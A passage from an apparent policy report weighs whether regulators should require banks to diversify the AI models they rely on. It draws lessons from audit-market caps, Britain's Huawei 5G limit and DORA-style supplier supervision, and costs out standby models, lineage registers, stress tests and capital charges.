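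In April 2019 the competition authority recommended joint audits for most of the 350 largest listed companies. Two firms, at least one from outside the Big Four, would examine the accounts and share responsibility for the result. In 2021 the government proposed a milder version called managed shared audit, in which a smaller firm would audit a meaningful part of a company, such as some of its subsidiaries, while the main auditor remained responsible for the whole. Ministers also wanted a reserve power to cap the Big Four's share of large audits if the market did not improve. They confirmed the plan in 2022.

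Joint and shared audits correspond to different uses of a second AI model. In a joint audit, both firms take responsibility for the same accounts, much as a bank might run two models on every loan application. A shared audit gives the smaller firm paid work and experience, but nobody checks the main auditor's part a second time. Similarly, a bank that gave a tenth of its applications to a less common model would help that model's developer stay in business but gain little protection on the rest.

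Opponents argued that smaller firms lacked the staff and international reach to audit the largest companies, and that using two auditors would cost more and could leave gaps between their work. A Big Four firm that reached its cap could also keep the simple, profitable clients and drop the risky ones, leaving the hardest audits to the least experienced firms. Similarly, if a cap forced some banks off the most popular AI model, small banks might lose access because they have the least bargaining power.

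None of these measures became law. The government promised a draft audit bill in 2024 but abandoned it in January 2026, saying it wanted to give priority to growth and avoid new costs for business. There is therefore no British evidence on whether a cap would have worked. France has long required many groups of companies to appoint two auditors, and the Big Four have a smaller share there than in Britain, though the two markets also differ in other ways.

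### Britain's 35 per cent cap on Huawei

In January 2020 the British government set a cap on telecoms suppliers that it considered a security risk, mainly Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. Ministers wanted operators to keep such suppliers out of the core of their 5G networks, which controls calls and data, and to limit them to 35 per cent of the rest. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the policy, gave operators physical quantities to measure, such as the number of base stations and the traffic that passed through them. For fibre broadband, operators were to count the homes and offices that the equipment could serve.

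The cap on Huawei's share was a compromise. It limited Britain's dependence on a supplier the government distrusted, but a very low cap would have increased dependence on Ericsson and Nokia, the only other companies that supplied equipment there on a comparable scale.

The 5G policy lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer be sure of managing the risk in its future products. In July ministers told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and to remove it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. They expected the January and July decisions together to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Ministers had no legal power to enforce such decisions until 2021. A 35 per cent limit remained for fibre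 broadband and as an interim step towards removal from 5G.

Removing a supplier can make a network more vulnerable to failures at the remaining suppliers. Suppose three suppliers provide 35, 35 and 30 per cent of a country's base stations. If the government bans one of the two larger suppliers and the others divide its share in proportion to their own, they end up with 54 and 46 per cent. A faulty update from the largest supplier could then disable 54 per cent of base stations instead of 35. The ban may still be right if the government fears espionage or sabotage more than accidents.

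Trusted suppliers do have such accidents. In December 2018 an expired digital certificate in Ericsson software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of O2, a British operator, for most of a day, and disrupted service at SoftBank in Japan. Banning AI models from a distrusted country could likewise protect banks from sabotage but leave them more exposed to a mistake by one of the remaining developers.

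The British government recognised the danger and announced £250 million in late 2020 to help new suppliers enter the market. It also promoted equipment with open interfaces, which let operators combine parts from different companies. This type of policy creates alternative suppliers before a limit makes them necessary, but it takes years.

In January 2020, EU member states and the European Commission agreed on recommended measures for 5G security, without setting a numerical limit on concentration. The measures included having operators use more than one supplier and avoid long-term dependence on any one of them. National governments decide how far to follow these recommendations. A progress report six months after the agreement found that countries were struggling to design multi-vendor rules because equipment from different suppliers did not always work together and some national markets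 were small.

### Supervising technology suppliers without capping them

Among existing rules, those for technology suppliers to the financial sector come closest to covering AI developers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Before a financial firm signs a contract for an important function, it must assess whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends heavily on that supplier or on closely connected ones. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several suppliers, but it may still decide to sign.

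European legislators chose not to set a cap because, according to the act's preamble, rigid limits might obstruct business and restrict firms' freedom to make contracts. As with the rule on small rating agencies, a firm must consider concentration but does not have to reduce it.

DORA goes further by extending supervision to the suppliers themselves. Financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, which three EU authorities use to identify critical providers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the criteria, including a provider's systemic importance, its role in firms' critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. The authorities designated 19 companies as critical in November 2025.

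Anthropic and OpenAI are not among them. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who helps lead the oversight work, indicated that AI companies had shown interest in joining the regime, but there is no timetable. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which sell access to AI models along with other cloud services. Supervisors may therefore be able to examine the servers that deliver a model without direct authority over the company that trained it.

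The registers would help a supervisor trace some shared models. If a bank's vendor sends queries to a developer's servers, the developer may appear in the bank's records as a subcontractor. But the registers would probably omit open-weight models that vendors download, unless banks also had to report base models.

Britain's regime for critical third parties is similar. The Treasury designates companies whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them. The first four, units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, came under oversight on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Stanciuc's *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (2026) reports that the Treasury had found that more than 65 per cent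 of UK organisations relied on the same four providers. The first group included no specialist AI developer, but Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) says the government expects to designate more companies over time.

Neither regime limits how many banks a designated company can serve. EU overseers can demand information, inspect a provider, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, impose penalties. Providers under the British regime must follow six fundamental rules on matters such as managing risk. Like other supervision of providers, this oversight can reduce outages. It can also reduce shared vulnerabilities if inspections cover the model as well as the servers, but it cannot reduce shared reactions.

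Supervision might even attract more customers to the largest suppliers, because a bank could treat designation as a sign of quality. British rules try to prevent this by forbidding designated suppliers from suggesting that regulators have endorsed them. But banks may still reasonably prefer a supplier that regulators inspect.

In the EU, a national supervisor can, as a last resort, order a financial firm to stop using a critical provider that has not dealt with a serious risk. The threat is credible only if the firm can move elsewhere. If hundreds of banks depend on one provider and have no replacement ready, the order would cause the disruption the supervisor wanted to avoid. Firms face some pressure to diversify even without a cap on concentration. Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, reports that regulators and risk officers see dependence on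 a few technology suppliers as an obstacle to resilience at clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets.

### Why some limits worked

| Rule | What it counts | Alternatives to the limited company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel large-exposures limit | Money at risk, as a share of core capital | Thousands of other borrowers | In routine use, with gaps |
| EU duty to consider a small rating agency | Agencies' revenue | Small agencies, mostly in local markets | No visible fall in concentration |
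| British cap on Huawei in 5G | Base stations and traffic | Two other large suppliers | Gave way to removal within six months |
| British cap on the Big Four | Large companies' audits | A few smaller firms | Never adopted |
| DORA and the British regime | No limit | A few large cloud companies | Too early to judge |

Being easy to measure helped the banking limit, but it was not enough in telecoms or credit ratings, even though base stations are easy to count and ESMA calculates rating agencies' revenue shares to two decimal places. The number of alternatives mattered at least as much. A bank that reaches its limit with one borrower can lend to another the next day, but a phone company needs years to replace its masts, and an international issuer may find that investors do not recognise a small agency's rating.

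A regulator's power over the supplier matters more when alternatives are scarce. A banking supervisor does not need authority over a bank's borrowers, because it can order the bank to lend them less. The British government could instruct phone companies but could not protect Huawei's supply of chips, so a US government decision overturned its plan. Financial supervisors would be in a similar position with AI. They can tell a bank to use a different model, but they generally cannot make a developer keep an old version available, reveal which other models its model learned from, or continue serving European customers when its own government objects.

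By these standards, a firm cap on AI models would be premature. The unit used to measure concentration would depend on untested assumptions, and supervisors lack direct authority over specialist developers. Alternatives exist for many uses, but it is unclear how quickly a bank could switch to another model or how differently that model would behave. A weaker rule asking each bank to consider a less common model would be easy to introduce, but the record of the rating rules suggests that most banks would keep the popular model and write an explanation for doing so.

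A regulator could sooner copy another part of the Basel standard, its reporting rule. A bank must report any exposure above 10 per cent of its core capital, well before it reaches the 25 per cent limit. A supervisor could similarly require banks to report when their dependence on an AI model passes a threshold, without capping that dependence. It would prescribe a formula for measuring dependence, like the one for loan approvals, and count tools built on the same base model together. Each bank would report only its own dependence, but the supervisor could add up the figures to see how much of the sector's lending relied on one base model, a kind of total that Archegos's banks lacked.

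## What a diversity requirement would cost, and how it compares with the alternatives

Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for a rule that would make banks or grid operators use different AI models. The closest is Meng and Chen's model of a market with many AI traders. In it, a multiplier that measures how much trading magnifies risk falls from 1.52 to 1.08 when the correlation between firms' signals drops from 0.7 to 0.3, "with minimal performance impact". But part of that fall comes from a change in how many firms use AI, and the calculation seems to leave out the cost of the contracts, engineers and tests that a second model needs.

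Official estimates for similar rules fill some of the gaps in the cost estimate, but they also show how uncertain any total must be. When the European Commission assessed DORA in 2020, it concluded that it could not quantify banks' one-off costs because their existing systems differed so widely.

### What a second model would cost one bank

The figures in the example below are invented except where a source is named. A mid-sized British bank uses one hosted model to assess loan applications, check suspicious payments and handle complaints. It processes a million cases a year at £1 each. Specialist staff cost £600 a day and work 220 days a year, and clerks cost £40 an hour. The bank now adds a second model from another developer, built on a different base model, and spreads the set-up cost over five years.

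If the second model is on standby, the bank pays a tenth of the normal usage fee to reserve capacity and run regular trials, and two specialists maintain it. If both models run on every case, the bank pays the full fee twice and needs four extra specialists. Clerks then spend 15 minutes on each of the 4 per cent of cases where the models disagree. Either way, the bank pays £300,000 for a resilience test, in which experts simulate an attack. Firms told the Commission that such tests cost €250,000 to €500,000.

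| Extra cost | Standby model | Two models always running |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier and agreeing a contract (100 days) | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Integration (450 or 700 days) | £270,000 | £420,000 |
| Validation (240 days) | £144,000 | £144,000 |
| Security review (50 days) | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Resilience test | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| **Set-up total** | **£804,000** | **£954,000** |
| Usage fees, per year | £100,000 | £1,000,000 |
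| Maintenance and retesting, per year | £264,000 | £528,000 |
| Reviewing disagreements, per year | None | £400,000 |
| **Yearly cost, including a fifth of set-up** | **£525,000** | **£2,119,000** |

The standby figure could easily be too low. If many banks reserve capacity with the same second supplier and the main supplier fails, they will all switch at once, and the second supplier's servers may be overloaded. Reserving half of normal capacity instead of a tenth would add £400,000 a year.

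Running both models costs four times as much as keeping one on standby, but it can save money while the main model is working normally, which a standby can't. Suppose each model misjudges 4 per cent of cases and half of those mistakes are shared. The clerks then see 20,000 of the main model's mistakes a year. If they always choose the right answer, running both models pays for itself once each corrected mistake saves the bank about £106.

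The cost of validation is the hardest to estimate, because regulators in some countries have not settled what validation should involve. In the United States, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced new guidance from three banking agencies in April. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance. The agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. An American diversity mandate would therefore require banks to add another model before regulators had decided how banks should check the one they already use.

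Many large banks have already taken a step toward meeting a diversity requirement. *Model dating game* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) reports that about half of the banks followed by Evident, a company that tracks AI in banking, work with more than one technology partner on their publicly known AI projects, more than double the share a year earlier. But a bank that uses one company's model for customer service and another's for fraud still has no backup for either task. The chief AI technologist for JPMorganChase's in-house language-model system told Evident that the difficulty lies in everything around a model, including making tools run securely on several models, rather than in getting access to one.

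Small firms would pay far more for each decision. A lender with 10,000 cases a year would need much the same contracts, integration and testing as the mid-sized bank, so a standby would cost it about £43 a case, compared with the bank's 52p. A regulator could exempt such lenders. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) made a similar exemption in 2026, when it excused the smallest credit unions from reporting new supplier contracts. Exemptions would do little harm to the sector's stability unless hundreds of small lenders used the same vendor.

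### When the expense is worthwhile

The best official figures for losses come from the Bank of England's *Appendix 6* (2023), a cost-benefit analysis of Britain's regime for critical suppliers. It uses three past incidents at individual banks, which cost about £189 million on average: a technology failure at RBS in 2012 (£158 million), a cyberattack on Tesco Bank in 2016 (£22.7 million), and TSB's failures in 2018 (£387.5 million). None of the three began at an outside supplier, so they only suggest how large the losses from a supplier's failure could be.

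Suppose a similar failure would cost the mid-sized bank £19 million. A standby that prevented the whole loss would be worthwhile if the bank otherwise faced at least one such failure every 36 years. Running two models all the time would have to prevent at least one every nine years to be worthwhile, not counting the everyday mistakes it would catch.

The result changes when many banks share the model. In the earlier example of ten banks, the shared model failed in 2 per cent of years. Each bank's expected loss is then £380,000 a year, less than the £525,000 cost of a standby, so a bank that counts only its own losses will not buy one. But if failing together makes each bank's failure m times as harmful to society, a standby is worthwhile for society once m exceeds about 1.4. Running two models at all times is worthwhile once m exceeds 5.6. Between these values, a rule requiring a standby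 would do more good than harm, but a rule requiring two models at all times would do so only if correcting everyday mistakes covered the difference.

Official analysis mostly leaves out this extra harm. To estimate the cost of a disruption at a supplier that serves five large firms, the Bank and its fellow regulators multiplied the average loss of £189 million by five, for a total of £947 million, which is the same as setting m to 1. The regulators say the total is probably too low, since markets might malfunction and people might miss wages or benefit payments. A cost-benefit analysis of model diversity would have to estimate that harm, because preventing it is the main reason to want the rule.

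### The cost of using a weaker model

A rule that makes some firms give up their preferred model may cost more than the direct expenses in the table. A bank cannot work out this extra cost from the test scores that suppliers publish. Mousavizadeh and Ayles count more than 150 scores that OpenAI released with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, but they point out that suppliers choose which results to show, and that a 25 per cent improvement on a niche test does not make a model 25 per cent better at drafting a bank's memos. They also argue that no model is best at everything a bank does, so the second supplier's model may be better at some tasks.

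A small difference in overall error rates can hide a large loss on hard cases. Suppose that 5 per cent of the mid-sized bank's million cases are hard. The preferred model and its rival each misjudge 2 per cent of the easy cases, but the preferred model misjudges 42 per cent of the hard ones and the rival 50 per cent. Their overall error rates are 4.0 and 4.4 per cent. If a mistake costs £50 on an easy case and £1,000 on a hard one, switching to the rival costs the bank £4 million a year, because all 4,000 extra mistakes are on hard cases. Multiplying those mistakes by the preferred model's average cost per mistake would give an estimate of only £2.2 million.

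How much of that loss a bank suffers depends on the form of the rule. A standby that runs for one week a year would cost about £77,000 in extra mistakes. A cap on the popular model's share would cost each bank that had to switch the full £4 million every year, eight times the yearly cost of a standby.

Open-weight models pose a similar problem because they often lag behind closed ones. Suppose the best open-weight model always matches the leading closed model of six months earlier, and leading models cut their error rate by a fifth every six months. When the closed model misjudges 4 per cent of cases, the open one misjudges 5 per cent, and it will keep making a quarter more errors even as both improve. However, the Financial Stability Board notes that recent open-weight models perform well and cost less. A slightly outdated model may also be good enough as a backup.

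### Too few suppliers

A cap works only if there are enough acceptable models to serve the whole market without any of them exceeding it. With n acceptable models, the cap cannot be lower than 1/n. If a supplier might withdraw, the cap cannot safely be lower than 1/(n − 1), because the remaining models must take over its customers. With four models, the lowest possible cap is 25 per cent, but the lowest that allows for the loss of one model is one-third. With three models, the lowest that allows for such a loss is 50 per cent.

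Politics can quickly reduce the number of models banks can choose from. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, October 2026) reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they use Chinese-developed technology. Even without a ban, a cautious bank may avoid Chinese models to spare itself the questions. American banks would then lose some of the alternatives that a diversity rule depends on.

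*Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, an article on Risk.net, reports that temporary US restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful models pushed foreign banks to diversify, as did rising costs. After the US government called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, Mousavizadeh and Ayles warned American banks that those tied to one provider might have to rebuild whole systems if it ran into trouble. Banks are therefore already diversifying to protect against losing a supplier, but these pressures give them much less reason to choose a model whose errors differ from those of other banks' models.

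### Side effects on security, audits and competition

Each model a bank adds is another system to patch, and its supplier is another company that holds customers' data. If each supplier has a 1 per cent chance of leaking data in a year, using two roughly doubles the chance of a leak. Audits also become harder. When two models reject a loan for different reasons, the bank must decide which reason to give the customer. If each developer updates its model three times a year, the bank has six changes to test, and after each one it must check whether the two models still fail on different cases.

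A diversity requirement could improve or worsen competition. A bank that can switch models has more bargaining power with its supplier. If a standby let the mid-sized bank refuse a 20 per cent price rise, the bank would save £200,000 a year, nearly two-fifths of the standby's cost. Trading firms might also recover some of the cost, because in a separate model by Meng and Chen, a profitable trading signal loses its value more slowly when AI traders' signals are less correlated.

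But a legal duty to have a second supplier also guarantees customers for whichever company comes second. If all ten banks keep the market leader and add the same runner-up, the runner-up can raise its prices because the banks must have a second supplier, and smaller developers gain nothing. A rule could reduce this problem by giving banks credit for using less common models, although those models may also be weaker.

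### Cheaper ways to limit an outage

Most of the alternatives address only one or two of the three kinds of failure. The costs in this table are rough and mix official estimates with figures from the bank example.

| Tool | Outage | Shared vulnerability | Shared reaction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby with a different base | Restores service | Helps once staff notice the fault | Little effect | £525,000 a year per bank |
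| Staff trained to take over | Restores urgent work | Helps once staff notice the fault | Helps if staff judge independently | £109,000 a year per bank |
| Supervision of suppliers | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely | None | About £500,000 a year per supplier |
| Lineage disclosure | Little effect | Speeds up warnings | Shows where to test | £4,000 to £86,000 per firm to set up |
| Sector-wide stress test | Tests recovery | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Perhaps €250,000 to €500,000 per bank |
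| Capital charge | Absorbs losses | Absorbs losses | Discourages it, if large enough | Set by the regulator |
| Circuit breaker | None | None | Limits sudden selling on exchanges | Low for a bank |
| Publicly funded model | Adds a supplier | Adds a different base | Helps only if it behaves differently | Perhaps hundreds of millions in public money |

A bank that only needs protection against outages can keep a second copy of the same model with another cloud company and skip the validation and most of the integration. This would cost about £256,000 a year, assuming 100 days of integration work and half a specialist's time for upkeep, which is roughly half the cost of adding a different model.

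Staff can also serve as the backup. The mid-sized bank handles about 2,740 cases a day, so at 15 minutes each it would need 91 clerks to replace the model completely, or nine to handle the most urgent tenth. Giving all 91 a day's practice every quarter would cost about £109,000 a year. This assumes they normally do other work and can leave it at short notice. Staff need the practice because people lose skills they do not use. Meng and Chen assume this happens in their simulation of AI trading, and recommend quarterly "fire drills" and regular tests of whether staff can override the system.

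Supervising the suppliers costs much less than requiring every large bank to have its own second model. The Bank of England estimated that each critical supplier would spend £660,000 to £930,000 to prepare for the British regime and about £500,000 a year after that. For 20 suppliers, the yearly cost is about £10 million. A standby model at each of the 153 large and medium-sized firms that the PRA counted in 2024 would cost about £80 million a year at the rate in the bank example, though firms that already have one would spend less.

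The benefit of supervision is harder to establish. The analysis found that the regime would be worth having if it prevented one major disruption every 27 years. The estimated net gain was £5 million a year if the regime cut the chance of a major disruption by three percentage points, and £62 million if it cut the chance by 10 per cent. Both assumed reductions came from earlier government assessments, not observation. European supervisors have meanwhile concentrated on recovery. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

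### Finding and fixing shared vulnerabilities

Lineage disclosure is probably the cheapest first step. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendix 4* (2024) estimated the cost of a similar rule, which would require 684 banks and insurers to keep registers of their important suppliers. Setting up a register would take a firm about 31 days of staff time on average. Across all the firms, setup would cost £3.6 million to £10.5 million, and updates would cost at most £120,000 a year. Small firms would pay roughly £5,000 to £9,000 each, while the upper estimate for large firms was about £86,000 each.

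The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *PS7/26* (2026), which set the final rules, reports that some firms thought these estimates too low. They said that preparing for DORA had cost far more than the PRA's figures implied and that small firms would bear high costs. The firms supplied no new figures, so the PRA kept its method, but it cut the number of questions. Even one added column in the register, for base models, could be among the most expensive to complete because the bank has to get the answer from its vendor.

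A register helps only after somebody has found a flaw, but shared testing could find more flaws before criminals do. The Global Treasurer's *Why the UK is Mulling a Centralised Testing Regime for Banking AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England and the British government were considering shared tests of general-purpose models, partly to spare each lender the work. If 100 banks would each spend 240 days validating the same model, a central test that did half of that work would save them 12,000 days in total. However, the banks might then all choose the models that passed.

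A standby model with a different base is still the best protection against a flaw that nobody has found, but the bank has to notice a problem, such as the main model approving forged documents, before it can switch. To catch such problems, the bank could also run the standby on a random tenth of cases and investigate when the two models start to disagree more often. In the example, the fee for reserved capacity would already cover those runs, and reviewing the disagreements would cost another £40,000 a year.

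If the market offers too few different base models, a government could pay for one. For scale, Britain's programme to attract new telecoms suppliers was worth £250 million. Spread over five years and the 684 firms in the PRA's register, that sum would come to about £73,000 per firm per year. That is less than a standby would cost, but firms would still have to pay to connect and test the public model, and £250 million might not buy one good enough for them to want. The case for funding it would be stronger if hospitals, grid operators and government departments used it too.

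### Which tools act on shared reactions

Official estimates are of little use for pricing the tools that act on shared reactions. For stress tests, the closest is the Commission's estimate that resilience testing of about 100 more institutions under DORA would cost €25 million to €50 million in total. Testing how AI models respond to bad news would involve different work, so those figures are only a guide. Meng and Chen want such tests to include a false signal that reaches every firm and the further price falls that the first sales cause.

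The Commission considered making financial firms hold more capital against technology risks in general, but chose DORA instead, calling capital charges "one of the most costly regulatory measures". It expected them to cost firms more than DORA's testing and control rules while improving resilience less.

A charge based only on a bank's own risk might be too small to matter. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* calculates that an AI agent in a fleet of 256 needs $153 of capital if the agents fail independently and $782 if they share a base model. The difference for the whole fleet is about $161,000. If capital costs a bank 10 per cent a year, sharing a base model would cost it about $16,000 a year, far less than any second model. A regulator would have to demand more than £5.2 million of extra capital to make the £525,000 standby the cheaper choice.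 The harm to other firms could justify that, but Toledo and colleagues point out that existing rules based on firms' size contain no measure of model diversity, so regulators would have to create one.

Trading curbs cost banks little, but badly designed ones can make markets less stable. In Meng and Chen's simulation of 500 institutions over about 20 years, a speed bump, which delays fast orders without halting the market, had this effect because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them. A circuit breaker halts everyone at once, so this result may not apply to it.

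In the same simulation, limiting how far institutions could rely on AI rather than human judgement reduced volatility by 26 per cent, while capping the correlation between signals at 0.5 brought only a modest improvement. The comparison was uneven because the correlation started at 0.6, so the cap required little change. The simulation also assumed that people's signals were independent of one another, which is doubtful when they read the same news or ask the same chatbot. Still, keeping trained people in charge of large sales and credit cuts would also help with outages and hidden flaws, and a regulator could require it without first deciding how to measure the similarity of two models.
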